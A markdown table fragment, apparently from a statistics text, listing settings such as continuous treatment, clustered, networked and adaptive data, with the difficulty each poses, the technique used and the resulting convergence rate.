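| Continuous treatment | Nobody received the exact treatment | Kernel and variance-based concentration | n^(−2/5), up to a logarithm |
| C equal clusters | Members are dependent | Cluster as the unit | √(v/C), times a factor that grows with cluster size |
| Network | No independent clusters | Independent traits and contacts, limited spread | Falls with pilot size, rises with target size |
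| Adaptive data, propensities of order t^(−a) | Later assignments depend on earlier outcomes | Martingale symmetrization and chaining | n^(−(1−a)/2) |
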